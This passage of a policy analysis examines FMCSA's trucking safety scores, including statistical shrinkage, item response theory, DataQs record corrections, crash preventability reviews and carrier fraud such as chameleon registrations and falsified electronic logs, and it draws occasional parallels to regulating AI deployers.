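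Suppose a is 2 and b is 40 truck-years, where one truck-year is one truck operating for one year. The group average is 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05 crashes per truck-year. A firm with one truck has one crash in two years, so its raw rate is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, ten times the average. A firm with 200 trucks has 40 crashes in the same two years, so its raw rate is 40 ÷ 400 = 0.10. The small firm looks five times as dangerous as the large one on raw rates.

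After shrinkage, the small firm's rate is (2 + 1) ÷ (40 + 2) = 0.071 and the large firm's is (2 + 40) ÷ (40 + 400) = 0.095, so the large firm now has the higher rate. This reversal makes sense because one crash could happen to any firm, while 40 crashes where an average firm would have had 20 are very unlikely to be bad luck. If the small firm had a second crash in those two years, its adjusted rate would also rise to 0.095.

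GAO estimated the constants from the records of all the carriers in its test, using a method it explains in an appendix. It assumed that each carrier has a true crash rate, that these rates follow a lopsided, bell-like curve called a gamma distribution, and that crashes then occur at random. Under those assumptions, b equals the average true rate divided by the variance of the true rates. The more widely carriers' true rates vary, the smaller b is and the more weight the formula gives to a short record.

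The same assumptions give a margin of error, which is the square root of (a + events), divided by (b + exposure). In the example, the small firm's rate is 0.071 plus or minus 0.041, and the large firm's is 0.095 plus or minus 0.015. A regulator could publish each firm's rate with its margin of error, and readers would see that the regulator knows little about the small firm.

Shrinkage makes it hard to tell careful small firms from reckless ones. If the one-truck firm had no crashes, its adjusted rate would be 0.048, barely better than the average of 0.05, so a careful owner with a single truck can't earn a good score on crashes alone. A reckless one can stay near the average for years. Someone also has to choose which group's average to use. In Volpe's test, carriers with five or fewer vehicles had 3.84 crashes per 100 vehicles and those with more than 500 had 2.98, so pulling small firms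 towards the average for the whole industry would make them look safer than they are.

Shrinkage doesn't add information. When GAO replaced the raw violation rates in its models with adjusted ones, the models were no better at predicting which carriers would crash. Shrinkage does improve the ranking, because it keeps companies with almost no data from filling the top of the list.

### The National Academies' proposal

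In 2017, the National Academies recommended that FMCSA spend two years developing a model based on item response theory, a method used to score exams, and replace SMS with it if it worked well. Item response theory uses students' answers to estimate each student's ability, how hard each question is, and how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. In the trucking version, each type of violation is a question and each carrier is a student.

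The model in the National Academies report has two stages. The first predicts how many inspections of each type a carrier will have, given its exposure and features such as where it drives and what it hauls. This is meant to stop a carrier from looking dangerous merely because it works in places with many inspectors. The second predicts how often an inspection will turn up each violation:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β + α × θ

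Here p is the probability that an inspection of this carrier finds this violation. θ (theta) is the carrier's underlying level of safety, which nobody observes directly. Across carriers, θ follows a bell curve with an average of 0. β (beta) reflects how common the violation is at an average carrier. α (alpha) is how sharply the violation separates safe carriers from unsafe ones, and it replaces FMCSA's severity weight. The software estimates α, β and θ together from all the carriers' records. Experts can supply starting values for α, but with enough data these have little effect on the estimates.

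*Item Response Theory Example Using Motor Carrier Management Information System Data* (Spertus 2017), an appendix to the report, tried a small version of the model on 865 carriers with at least 100 vehicles each and 35 types of unsafe driving violation. Higher values of θ meant less safe. For following too closely, α was 0.87 and β was −5.5. An inspection of an average carrier would therefore find this violation 0.4 percent of the time, and an inspection of a carrier with a θ of 2, worse than about 98 percent of carriers, would find it 2.3 percent of the time. For speeding by 15 mph or more under state or local law, α was only 0.46, and the probability rose from 0.5 to 1.2 percent. Following too closely was thus a better sign of a carrier with many violations than this kind of speeding, and about as good a sign as texting, although SMS gives texting twice the weight.

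But α measures how closely a violation goes together with other violations, not with crashes, because the model doesn't use crash data. When Spertus compared θ with the carriers' crash rates, the correlation was 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. θ was also almost the same as the number of unsafe driving violations per inspection, which anyone can calculate by division. Spertus called this a toy model and warned against judging the full version by it. Still, the trial used large fleets with plenty of data, and it gave no sign that the method would predict crashes much better than a simple count.

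A stronger argument for the model is that it shows how uncertain each score is. The National Academies proposed ranking carriers by the probability that they are truly among the worst, rather than by their estimated scores. In their example, FMCSA wants to find the worst two carriers out of five. One carrier has an estimated score of 0.65, but it is based on so little data that the carrier has only a 60 percent chance of being in the worst two. Another has a slightly better score of 0.45, but it is based on much more data and the carrier's chance is 96 percent, so that carrier should get the visit.

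A drawback, which the Academies acknowledged, is that small carriers' scores are so uncertain that very few would ever have a high probability of being among the worst. FMCSA would have to rank small carriers separately to identify the worst of them. The Academies also suggested a way to set a fixed standard instead of a relative one. FMCSA would estimate the crash rate per mile for each value of θ and flag any carrier whose predicted rate was probably above a limit. Fewer carriers would then be flagged if the whole industry got safer, which can't happen with percentiles.

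### FMCSA's simpler redesign

FMCSA developed a model of this kind and announced in February 2023 that it would not adopt it. According to FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024), the agency rejected the model because it was too complex and did not accurately identify the carriers that needed intervention. Only seven commenters addressed the decision, and five supported it. The American Trucking Associations said it was important that the method be easy to explain to drivers and carriers. The Truck Safety Coalition disagreed and suggested running the model alongside SMS as an extra form of oversight.

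In November 2024, FMCSA instead approved a set of changes to its scoring. It combined 959 violations into about 116 groups, so that a problem counts once even if the inspector wrote it up as several violations. It replaced the severity scale of 1 to 10 with weights of 1 or 2. It moved drug and alcohol violations into Unsafe Driving, because there were too few of them to identify dangerous carriers on their own, and split Vehicle Maintenance so that faults a driver should have noticed have their own category. Carriers would get percentiles only in categories where they had a violation in the past year. Proportionate percentiles would replace the peer groups, so a carrier's percentile would no longer jump when it moved from one group to another.

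Several commenters worried that a two-point scale would treat serious and trivial violations too much alike. FMCSA replied that whether a violation had occurred mattered more than giving each violation a customized weight. It had tested three simplified scales, and the carriers flagged using weights of 1 or 2 had the highest crash rate. The full redesign would flag 3 percent more carriers than the current method. The flagged carriers would have a crash rate of 7.77 per 100 vehicles, which is 10 percent higher than under the current method and compares with a national rate of 5.00.

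The gain is modest and rests on FMCSA's own comparison of groups, the same type of evidence as Volpe's test. Even so, the cruder scale did no harm, and GAO's results help explain why. If most violations are too rare for anyone to measure their link to crashes, the difference between a 4 and a 7 was mostly opinion, and removing it loses little.

The redesign does less about small companies. None of its seven main changes moves a rate based on three inspections towards the average or gives it a margin of error. FMCSA also declined to adjust for differences between states in how often inspectors find violations. It said that an adjustment did not improve the identification of high-risk carriers in its models and would undermine a grant program that encourages states to tailor enforcement to local conditions. The American Trucking Associations objected that scores often reflect where a carrier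 operates rather than how safely it operates.

The 2024 notice left the launch date to a later announcement, and the June 2026 method still used the old categories and weights.

### Accuracy and a formula carriers can check

The National Academies argued that item response theory would make the system more transparent, because the weights would come from data and anyone could see how much each violation contributed. That is true for a statistician, but a carrier would find the system much harder to follow. Under SMS, a company can work out its own measure with a calculator and recalculate it after getting a violation removed. Under the Academies' model, its score would depend on hundreds of parameters that FMCSA would re-estimate every month from 20 to 30 million observations. The score could change because the weights had changed, and the company could not check the result without the full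 data and the software.

A carrier can't fully check its SMS score either, because calculating its percentile requires the other carriers' measures. But it can see which records went into the score and how much each one counted against it. A carrier that wants to dispute its score needs this information more than it needs optimal weights.

Giving that up might be worthwhile for a large gain in accuracy, but nobody has shown one so far. The trial produced a correlation of 0.23, FMCSA reported that its own version picked out the wrong carriers, and a scale with two weights performed at least as well as the more complex alternatives FMCSA tested.

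Shrinkage is a better trade-off. It adds one published constant to the numerator of a company's rate and another to the denominator, then divides, so a company could check its adjusted rate by hand and see exactly how correcting one record would change it. It would also suit AI deployers because many of them, like many carriers, will have too little data for a raw rate to mean much, whether they have few sessions or few incidents.

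Complicated models can still help design the formula. FMCSA's redesign grew out of its work on item response theory. The agency used a related technique, factor analysis, to see which violations tend to occur together, and found that drug and alcohol violations belonged with unsafe driving. Carriers don't have to run the factor analysis and only need to know which category a violation is in and whether it counts for 1 or 2.

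## Errors in trucking records and the right to correct them

Some of the records behind a carrier's score arrive late, some name the wrong company, and many crashes are never reported to FMCSA. Carriers can ask for corrections through an online system called DataQs, which FMCSA overhauled in 2026. DataQs handles disputes about whether a record is accurate, while a separate FMCSA program considers whether the carrier could have prevented a crash.

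### Missing, late and misassigned records

Missing crashes are probably the biggest fault in the records. Research cited by the National Academies found that in the early 2000s FMCSA's file lacked 15 to 30 percent of reportable crashes, depending on the state. *Estimating Motor Carrier Management Information System Crash File Underreporting from Carrier Records* (2017), a University of Michigan study for FMCSA, compared the file with the internal records of six carriers that agreed to take part. It identified 7,245 reportable crashes, and FMCSA's file contained about 66 percent of them. The gap is large, though these six carriers may not be typical.

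About 56 percent of the missing crashes apparently had no police report, so states could not have reported them to FMCSA. The others were in state files, but more than half of those had a missing or incorrect DOT number, which identifies the carrier in FMCSA's records. The researchers concluded that officers had left the number out because they did not think the crash was reportable. States had sent FMCSA the crashes with incorrect numbers, but the researchers could not find them under the right company. The 66 percent figure is therefore slightly too low, and some of the crashes with incorrect numbers may have counted against another company.

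The carriers' own files were also incomplete. They were missing 589 crashes that FMCSA knew about, and the carriers had wrongly classed another 303 as not reportable. Together, these crashes make up 12 percent of the total. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own incidents, as California does with AI developers, should not expect a complete count even from companies willing to cooperate.

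Missing records distort a ranking more when some carriers lose a larger share than others. The Michigan researchers found that states were less likely to report crashes in which all the trucks had in-state plates, which makes local carriers look safer. Reporting rates also differ between states. Suppose two carriers have 20 reportable crashes each, one in a state that reports 85 percent of crashes and the other in a state that reports 70 percent. FMCSA sees 17 crashes for the first and 14 for the second, so the first looks 21 percent more dangerous.

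Late reports distort scores in a similar way. DOT Office of Inspector General's *Actions Are Needed To Strengthen FMCSA’s Compliance, Safety, Accountability Program* (2014) found that states had reported almost 19 percent of 136,810 crashes from 2010 after FMCSA's 90-day target. A crash reported four months late has triple weight in SMS for only two months instead of six. An FMCSA official blamed a software problem in some states. Timeliness improved, with 30 states rated "good" for it in every month of 2012, up from 27 in 2011.

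Other records name the wrong company. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that this was the most common complaint among challenges that led to a correction. The wrongly named carrier has a reason to complain, but the carrier that actually had the crash benefits from the error and is unlikely to report it. Because carriers generally dispute only the errors that hurt them, a system that depends on complaints makes the records more accurate but also biases them in carriers' favor.

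Many crash records do not identify the trucking company. In the two years to November 2015, according to the National Academies, 75,399 of the 312,590 crashes in FMCSA's file (24 percent) had no DOT number, so FMCSA could not count them in any carrier's score. Some did not belong in a carrier's score anyway, because states also report crashes of trucks operated by government agencies and other non-commercial owners. Only 8 percent of inspections lacked a number, perhaps because inspectors have access to the driver's papers. AI incident records would need an equivalent of the DOT number, since a customer who complains about a chatbot may not know which company runs it or whose model it uses.

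The data that carriers supply about themselves are often out of date. Between January 2011 and February 2013, only about 401,000 of roughly 803,000 active interstate carriers updated their registration as required. Among carriers with enough data for a score, about 9 percent had not updated their registration, and about 13 percent had zero vehicles on file, which prevents FMCSA from properly calculating an Unsafe Driving or crash measure for them.

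### The same conduct, recorded differently

Even when a record is complete, on time and attached to the right carrier, the points it adds can depend on which inspector wrote it. The National Academies give the example of a truck that slides off a winter road because the driver was going too fast. An inspector can record this as a failure to use caution in hazardous conditions (severity 5), as speeding (severity 1) or as a violation of local law (severity 0). In the first six months, these choices add 15, 3 or 0 points, which would raise the measure of a carrier with five trucks by 3, 0.6 or 0. Similarly, a driver without a medical card can add anywhere from 1 to 8 severity points to the company's record.

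This happens partly because inspectors use different, unstandardized software to turn their notes into violation codes. The Academies recommended making the programs consistent. A correction system can't do much about this, because each of the codes is arguably right. FMCSA's planned severity scale of 1 or 2 would at least narrow the differences in severity between codes.

Inspectors may also fail to file a report when they find nothing wrong. The Academies cite evidence of this from the American Transportation Research Institute in 2014, though they were unsure how far the problem persisted. Suppose a carrier has ten inspections and three find a violation, a rate of 0.30. If the inspectors never file three of the clean reports, the rate rises to 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43. The carrier can request the missing reports through DataQs, which covers incomplete as well as incorrect data, but only if it knows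 they are missing.

States also differ in how often they agree to correct a record. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that California had made a correction in 78 percent of the disputes it closed and Connecticut in 26 percent. A Connecticut official attributed the state's low rate to training, since officers who enter data correctly leave less to fix. That may be true, but strict reviewers could also produce a low rate. Testing the two explanations would require sending identical disputes to reviewers in several states.

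### DataQs before the reform

FMCSA adopted DataQs in response to guidelines for federal agencies that publish information, according to its 2023 notice in the Federal Register. A 2000 spending act led the White House budget office to issue the guidelines, which required agencies to let affected people seek corrections, to set time limits for decisions and to provide an appeal. States must take part in DataQs to receive money from the Motor Carrier Safety Assistance Program (MCSAP), FMCSA's largest grant program, which supports more than 12,000 enforcement officers.

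FMCSA sent most correction requests to the state agency that had supplied the record. If the agency refused, the carrier could ask it to reconsider, but the same office could handle the second request, and carriers complained that the same person often did. The second decision was final. A few states did more. Minnesota, for example, sent appeals to a review team that included people from the industry, according to Overdrive's *DataQs reform* (2025), a report in a magazine for truckers who own their trucks. The National Tank Truck Carriers, a trade group, told FMCSA that inspectors often refused to correct a mistake even when they saw evidence of it.

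A court ruling could also clear a record. A driver stopped for speeding may get both a violation on the inspection report, which counts in SMS, and a traffic ticket, which a court can dismiss. In early 2014, FMCSA let each state decide case by case whether a dismissed ticket should affect the violation. That June, it published its adjudicated citations policy, which set a common rule. The violation comes off the record if the court dismisses the ticket or finds the driver not guilty. If the court convicts the driver of a lesser charge, the violation stays but its severity falls to 1.

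The policy helps only drivers who got a ticket, because if an officer writes up a violation without issuing one, the carrier has nothing to take to court. States and drivers can also disagree about what counts as a dismissal. In one of FMCSA's examples, a court dismisses a speeding ticket but the driver pays court costs, and the state argues that the costs were a punishment and therefore equivalent to a conviction. Courts are also slow, and Adam Mackey, a trucker quoted by Overdrive, said he sent several letters and received several denials over six to eight months before getting a chance at a hearing.

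In September 2023, FMCSA proposed to hear appeals itself after a state had refused a request twice. It would normally have accepted only cases that depended on the meaning of a regulation or policy. For example, an inspector might cite a driver because an electronic logging device on the center console is not in the driver's view. The rule requires the device to be "visible", and the driver might argue that this only means it must not be hidden. FMCSA might have taken that case, but it would have rejected an appeal from a driver who simply denied tailgating.

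Most commenters supported a federal appeal, but the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which certifies inspectors, said an appeal that excluded most requests was not worth the effort. FMCSA dropped the idea in July 2025, agreeing that such a narrow appeal would not fix the unfairness of the states' own reviews. It instead proposed setting rules for those reviews and requiring states to follow them as a condition of the grants.

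### The 2026 requirements

FMCSA published the final rules, *Revisions to DataQs Requirements for MCSAP Grant Funding*, in April 2026. In 2024, DataQs received 8,314 requests about crashes and 63,548 about inspections and violations. FMCSA publishes data on about 3 million inspections and more than 180,000 vehicles in crashes each year, so there was roughly one request for every 47 inspections and one for every 22 vehicles in crashes. Both rates are higher than in 2012 and 2013, when carriers and others disputed 1 percent of records. The number of requests is a poor guide to the number of errors, because a carrier may not notice a mistake or may not think it worth disputing.

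States must now offer three stages of review:

| Stage | Who decides | Who may not decide | State's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | The state agency's DataQs analyst | The officer who issued the violation, if acting alone and refusing the request | 21 days |
| Reconsideration | An expert or panel within the agency | Anyone who decided the initial review, the issuing officer, or that officer's immediate supervisor | 21 days |
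| Final review | A senior official, or another process that ensures an independent decision | Anyone involved in either earlier decision | 45 days |

The issuing officer can therefore still help refuse a request at the first stage, but not at the second. States must accept requests for three years after an inspection and five years after a crash.

A state that refuses to change a record must explain its specific reasons in writing, name the decision-maker, list the evidence it reviewed, and tell the carrier how to appeal if another stage of appeal remains. This responds to a common complaint that states closed requests without any explanation. It should also make appeals more useful, because a carrier that knows why it lost can address those reasons. States do not have to give a full explanation when they close a request because the carrier sent too little information or did not reply.

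Whoever makes the request bears the entire burden of proof. A carrier must explain what is wrong with the record and supply documents where necessary. On appeal, it must also explain why the state's reasoning was wrong, or the state can reject the appeal without considering it further. If the carrier introduces relevant new evidence that the state did not request, the case returns to the first stage.

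This burden is reasonable when the dispute is about which company was operating a truck, since the carrier should have the papers. It is much harder to meet when a driver disputes an officer's claim that he was following too closely. Without video, the driver has no obvious way to disprove the claim, so it stays on the record.

The California Highway Patrol expected extra work and trouble convening panels, and the Kansas Highway Patrol feared more requests backed by false documents. FMCSA replied that states could use grant money to hire and train staff, and that states with similar reviews had reported fewer repeat requests.

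### How often requests succeed

Carriers win a substantial share of disputes. Challenges to violations succeed 39 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any category, according to the consultancy Trucksafe, which cites FMCSA data. In older figures from the DOT Office of Inspector General, states made corrections in response to 71 percent of inspection-data requests with supporting documents and 53 percent of those without. The two sets of figures may not cover the same kinds of request, so the difference does not prove that states have become stricter.

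Reviewers have agreed to change 39 percent of the violations that carriers challenged, even though most of those reviewers worked for the agency that supplied the record. This is good evidence that serious errors exist. But it doesn't show that 39 percent of all violations are wrong, because carriers presumably challenge the ones they have the best chance of overturning.

A person quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking estimated that about a third of the correction requests they saw came from paid third parties and had no merit. That is one person's impression, but it helps explain why FMCSA was reluctant to give carriers any benefit merely for filing one.

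### A dispute can outlast several scores

A state has 87 days to complete all three stages: 21 for each of the first two and 45 for the final review. The carrier has 30 days to appeal after each of the first two decisions, so a dispute can last 147 days. The state's deadline also pauses for up to 14 days while it waits for information it has requested from the carrier. One such pause at each stage would bring the total to 189 days. FMCSA originally proposed 30 days for the final review but extended it after police groups said that panels would be hard to schedule.

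A dispute that lasts 147 days usually spans four or five monthly score updates. Commenters asked FMCSA to take disputed records off its public websites until the state reached a decision. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Aims to Improve DataQs Process* (2025) reports that FMCSA refused because carriers could then temporarily improve their records by filing frivolous requests. The April 2026 rules also contain no instruction to leave a disputed record out of the score, so it presumably counts in full until the state changes it.

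A violation recorded against the wrong company can give a small carrier an alert when it should have no score. Suppose the company with five trucks has three violations for following too closely, each from a separate inspection, and one really belongs to another company. Its own two inspections with violations are too few for an Unsafe Driving percentile, but the mistaken third gives it a percentile and very possibly an alert. If the carrier disputes the record at once but wins only at the final stage, it could have that alert for about five months. By then, the violation would have spent most of its six months at triple weight. The same mistake would raise the measure of the carrier with 100 trucks and 60 violations only from 8.85 to 9.

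States can also miss their deadlines. The bus company Greyhound proposed that FMCSA automatically grant a request if the state caused a long delay, and deny it if the carrier did. FMCSA refused, saying that decisions had to depend on whether the claim was valid. That is reasonable, because a state agency's slow reply doesn't show that an inspector was wrong about a truck's brakes.

But the consequences of delay are lopsided. If a carrier doesn't answer a question within 14 days, the state can close its request, although the carrier can reopen it later by sending the information. If a state is late, the carrier has no remedy. FMCSA will measure what share of requests each state answers on time, publish the results and consider them when it reviews the state's grant, which may improve response times on average.

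As a middle course, FMCSA could have left a disputed record out of the score once the state missed its deadline, and put it back if the state later upheld it. A trucking company would then gain nothing from a frivolous request as long as the state replied on time, but a flood of such requests could make the state late.

### Who has the last word

On October 16, 2026, FMCSA announced that all 50 states had put the new procedures in place. Washington, D.C., and the US territories comply too, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026). The rules were due to take effect in mid-September, so a dispute filed on the first day could run until early February 2027 even without pauses. It is too soon to tell whether the extra stages lead to better decisions.

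The main objection is that the state still makes the decision at every stage. Brown (2026), a former small-fleet owner who supports roadside enforcement, argues in *The Need for an Independent Final Appeal in DataQs Reform* that carriers should be able to take an unresolved dispute to someone outside the state system that produced the record. The Truckload Carriers Association similarly warned FMCSA that bias could persist if every reviewer came from the same agency. A state may ask an outside party to review the case at the final stage, but that party only makes a recommendation.

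FMCSA's 2026 approach covers far more cases than the federal appeal proposed in 2023, which would normally have excluded disputes about facts. Any carrier with a reasoned objection can now get a second and a third reviewer, which is a real improvement over asking the same person twice. I think the 2026 approach is much better for trucking companies.

When FMCSA dropped the federal appeal, it gave up a way to resolve differences in how states interpret its policy. Suppose one state treats court costs as equivalent to a conviction and another does not. FMCSA can advise both on what its policy means, but it will not settle the dispute, and each state's decision is final. Two carriers with identical court rulings could then have different scores. FMCSA could have dealt with this problem by keeping a narrow federal appeal on questions of interpretation and leaving other decisions to the states.

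### Crashes the carrier could not have prevented

An accurate crash record can still be unfair. If a drunk driver runs into a legally parked truck and a tow truck has to remove the car, the crash is reportable. According to the National Academies, SMS in 2017 counted every reportable crash regardless of the carrier's role. An ordinary DataQs request does not help, because the crash did happen. In an example from its 2023 Federal Register notice, FMCSA would not remove a crash even though the carrier's insurer had found the carrier not at fault, because FMCSA's file records which vehicles were involved, not who was to blame.

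FMCSA considers blame in its Crash Preventability Determination Program. The agency started a trial in 2017 that covered eight types of crash, made the program permanent in 2020 with 16 types, and expanded it to 21 in December 2024. Eligible crashes include those in which another driver hit the truck from behind, drove the wrong way or was under the influence of alcohol. The 2024 expansion also made any other crash eligible if a video shows the sequence of events, which favors carriers that have bought dashboard cameras.

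The carrier submits the police report and any other evidence, and FMCSA decides whether the crash was preventable. Under federal rules, a crash is preventable if a driver using normal judgment and foresight could have foreseen it and avoided it without risking another kind of mishap. If FMCSA decides the crash was not preventable, it leaves the crash out of the carrier's Crash Indicator but keeps it on the public record with a note. Overdrive reports that the new DataQs deadlines do not apply to these decisions because the deadlines cover only data that belong to the states.

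FMCSA has found that more than nine in ten of the eligible crashes it reviewed were not preventable. This rate can't be generalized to all truck crashes, because carriers choose which crashes to submit and have no reason to submit one that their driver caused. The eligible types are also mostly ones in which somebody else was clearly at fault.

Carriers' choice of whether to file biases the scores as well as the success rate of requests. Suppose two carriers of the same size each have ten crashes, including four they could not have prevented. The first has a safety manager who submits all four, and FMCSA removes them. The second is busy and submits none. The first then has six crashes in its score and the second has ten, so the second looks 67 percent more dangerous although their records are equally good. Because the Crash Indicator is a percentile, each successful request can also worsen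 the rank of carriers that did not file.

Removing these crashes may not make the score a better predictor. FMCSA studied the question before it started the program and reported in January 2015 that weighting crashes by the carrier's role did not appear to improve predictions of later crash rates when all crashes were counted. A carrier whose trucks are often hit by other drivers may work on busier or more dangerous roads, and it will probably be hit again. Removing those crashes also leaves less data about companies that had little to begin with.

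However, the result depends on what the score is supposed to predict. An insurer may want to predict every future crash, including those that other drivers will cause. A regulator deciding whose management to investigate should care more about crashes that the carrier could prevent. Leaving some crashes out of a score can make it worse at predicting all crashes but better at predicting preventable ones, so a test that counts all later crashes isn't enough to decide whether FMCSA should leave them out.

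Rulings from the program also cannot easily show whether removing crashes that carriers could not have prevented improves the scores. Suppose carriers have 100 crashes, 40 of which they could not have prevented, and they submit 15 and win 14. The 86 crashes left in the scores still include 26 that were not preventable, or about 30 percent, so a test might find little improvement because so few were removed. A test could also overstate the improvement. Carriers that file requests may be better managed and crash less for that reason, which would make the removed crashes look less informative than they are.

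FMCSA could run a fair test by reviewing a random sample of crashes, whether or not the carriers had requested a review, and comparing how well preventable and other crashes predict later ones. Better police data would make this easier. The National Academies urged states to adopt a common set of crash details, including contributing circumstances and information about the other vehicles and drivers, and noted that these could help FMCSA judge preventability. With such data, FMCSA could assess every reported crash by the same rules, and a company's score would no longer depend on whether it had time to request a review.

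## How trucking companies game the scores

Some carriers deliberately distort their safety records. A carrier can escape a bad record by registering as a new company, overstate how much it drives, falsify its drivers' hours or send forged evidence to DataQs. It can also park its trucks when it expects inspectors. Researchers have measured how carriers respond to inspections, but evidence of fraud comes mostly from suspicious registrations and individual cases.

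### Starting again under a new name

A chameleon carrier registers again under a new DOT number, sometimes with the same owner, trucks and drivers, so it starts with an empty record and no percentile.

In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. Federal investigators concluded that the operator was a chameleon carrier, a reincarnation of a company that FMCSA had ordered off the road two months earlier. GAO found that at the time, a banned company could apply online under its old name, address and phone number, and FMCSA had no process for detecting it. In 2009, GAO identified 20 bus companies as likely reincarnations of banned ones. In one California case, FMCSA had shut down the old company over an unpaid fine of about $5,000, and the new company had the old one's brochures and business cards on its counter.

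For its 2012 study, GAO compared everyone who registered between 2005 and 2010 with all carriers registered since 1974, using details such as names, addresses, phone numbers and tax numbers. GAO counted a new applicant as a suspect if it closely matched an older carrier that had a motive to disappear, such as a crash that injured or killed someone, a fine, an order to stop operating, or bankruptcy. A 2008 applicant that matched an older carrier on six details was not a suspect, because the older carrier had no such motive.

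GAO found 759 suspects among 2005 applicants and 1,136 among 2010 applicants. Most of the increase came from growth in applications, since the suspects' share rose only from 1.5 to 1.7 percent. Of the 5,640 suspects over the six years, 18 percent had a crash that injured or killed someone by the end of 2010, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. The suspects' crashes killed 217 people.

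These carriers are only suspected chameleons, because a family may reorganize its business after a death or divorce, and unrelated companies may choose the same name. To test for such innocent matches, GAO checked how often older carriers without a motive matched a new applicant. Carriers with a motive were about twice as likely to match. If innocent matches are equally common in both groups, roughly half of the suspects had an innocent explanation. GAO's method would also miss an owner who registered with a relative's name and a new phone number, so the true number of chameleons could be higher or lower than its count.

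GAO did not adjust the threefold difference in crashes for fleet size or mileage. Thousands of new applicants leave the industry soon after applying, and those that never run a truck cannot crash. Suspects may be more likely to have a working fleet from the start. The comparison is good enough to justify checking suspects first, but it does not show that they are three times as dangerous per mile.

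### Checking new applicants

After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began to vet every bus company that applied to carry paying passengers, and it added household movers in 2009. Software compared each application with the records of carriers that had done badly, and then a small team checked company websites and state filings and consulted local officials. By May 2011, the team had vetted 5,777 applicants and rejected 1,408, for various reasons. Another 527 would-be movers changed their applications to freight, which FMCSA did not vet. Officials suspected that some did this to avoid the checks.

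Freight carriers made up about 94 percent of the carriers GAO suspected of being chameleons. GAO calculated that FMCSA could vet the suspicious freight carriers by adding two or three specialists to the six it had. According to GAO, FMCSA adopted GAO's approach and extended vetting to all new applicants in February 2016. But FMCSA has less data to work with than GAO did. GAO matched carriers partly by a business identification number from the data company Dun & Bradstreet, and FMCSA's *Implementation of Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* points out that new applicants often do not have one.

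FMCSA can stop a chameleon much more easily at this stage than later. An applicant has to satisfy FMCSA that it is fit to operate, but after granting permission, FMCSA has to prove that the new company is really the old one. In 2012, the agency was gathering evidence to meet both a state and a federal legal standard because it was unclear which applied. The fine for a first evasion was $200 to $500, at most a tenth of the fine that the California bus company had left unpaid. FMCSA could also make the new company pay the old one's fines, but only after proving the connection.

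In May 2026, FMCSA opened a new registration system, Motus, to all carriers. It replaced a set of loosely connected applications in which applicants could easily hide their identities, according to *FMCSA's Motus* (Dills, 2026). *FMCSA readies launch of new motor carrier registration system* (Cannon, 2026) reports that new applicants and about 800,000 existing registrants must now scan identity documents and pass a facial recognition check. At the launch, the Department of Transportation said there might be several thousand suspicious registration numbers tied to fraudulent carriers, according to *Motus Is Live* (Truck Driver News).

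*Motus has promise despite kinks* (2026), a column by Heller that gives the view of the Truckload Carriers Association, describes early glitches that have caused trouble for fleets. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that FMCSA has also warned carriers about fake websites that imitate Motus. FMCSA can fix these problems, but a more lasting limit is that a face scan confirms who is applying, not who will run the company. A banned owner could still ask a cousin to register.

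A bill introduced in 2026 would make it easier to remove chameleons that get through, by letting the transportation secretary deactivate certain DOT numbers immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026). That would avoid months of litigation, but a mistaken match could shut down an honest company before anyone had heard its side.

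Shrinkage would not solve the problem, because it gives a company with no data the average for its group. The 200-truck firm with an adjusted rate of 0.095 crashes per truck-year could re-register and start again at 0.05. A regulator could reduce the reward for re-registering by starting new companies at the average for new companies, if that is worse than the group average, and by carrying over the old record when it has proved that the two companies are connected. Regulators would need to treat AI deployers the same way, since relaunching a chatbot under a new company name is probably easier than moving a fleet of trucks.

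### Inflating the denominator

A carrier can lower its Unsafe Driving and crash measures by overstating its mileage or fleet size. Suppose the five-truck carrier with 45 points runs tractors that each drive 80,000 miles a year. If it reports 160,000 miles per tractor, its measure falls from 45 ÷ 5 = 9 to 45 ÷ (5 × 1.6) = 5.6.

Inventing trucks works more slowly, because FMCSA averages the current fleet size with the sizes from six and 18 months ago. If the carrier claims ten trucks, its measure drops to 6.75 at first and reaches 4.5 only when all three figures are false. Neither lie helps in categories where the measure is divided by the number of inspections, because officers record the inspections.

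How often carriers do this is unknown. Many registrations are out of date, but that is not evidence of fraud. A company that forgets to report new trucks makes its score worse, while one that forgets to remove old trucks makes its score better. FMCSA's cutoff of 200,000 miles per vehicle catches absurd claims but not a false claim of 160,000.

An independent count would be a better defense. FMCSA could compare a carrier's reported mileage with odometer readings or with the electronic logs that most long-distance trucks already keep. A similar check might be easier for AI, because a deployer that pays a developer for each use of a model leaves a billing record. A deployer that claimed ten million chatbot sessions but had paid for one million would need to explain the difference.

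### Falsified driving hours

Federal rules limit how long truckers may drive and work before resting. Since December 2017, most drivers subject to these rules have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. Falsifying the log helps a carrier's Hours-of-Service score in two ways, because the officer does not record a violation and the inspection still counts as clean in the score's denominator.

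The owner of a Rhode Island trucking company admitted in federal court that he had altered thousands of electronic entries for about 20 drivers, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Carrier Admits to Falsifying Fatal Crash Records* (2020). Drivers at a 200-truck fleet alleged in sworn statements that an on-demand editing service routinely gave them extra hours, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*.

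On November 12, 2026, FMCSA removed 133 logging devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and the providers withdrew the other 12. FMCSA alleged that some providers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time, and that some uploaded false logs during inspections (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). Other logs showed trucks traveling at up to 130 mph. An impossible speed like this appears when someone shortens the driving time but not the distance. A 520-mile trip takes eight hours at 65 mph, so a log that shows only four hours implies 130 mph.

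Manufacturers certify their own devices, so a dishonest one can get onto the list by declaring that its device meets the rules. The American Trucking Associations wants independent certification instead. FMCSA has relied on removing bad devices afterwards, and revoked 38 in 2025, over 80 percent more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) notes that carriers have 60 days to replace a device revoked in November. Dishonest carriers can use that time, which honest ones need, to find another lenient manufacturer.

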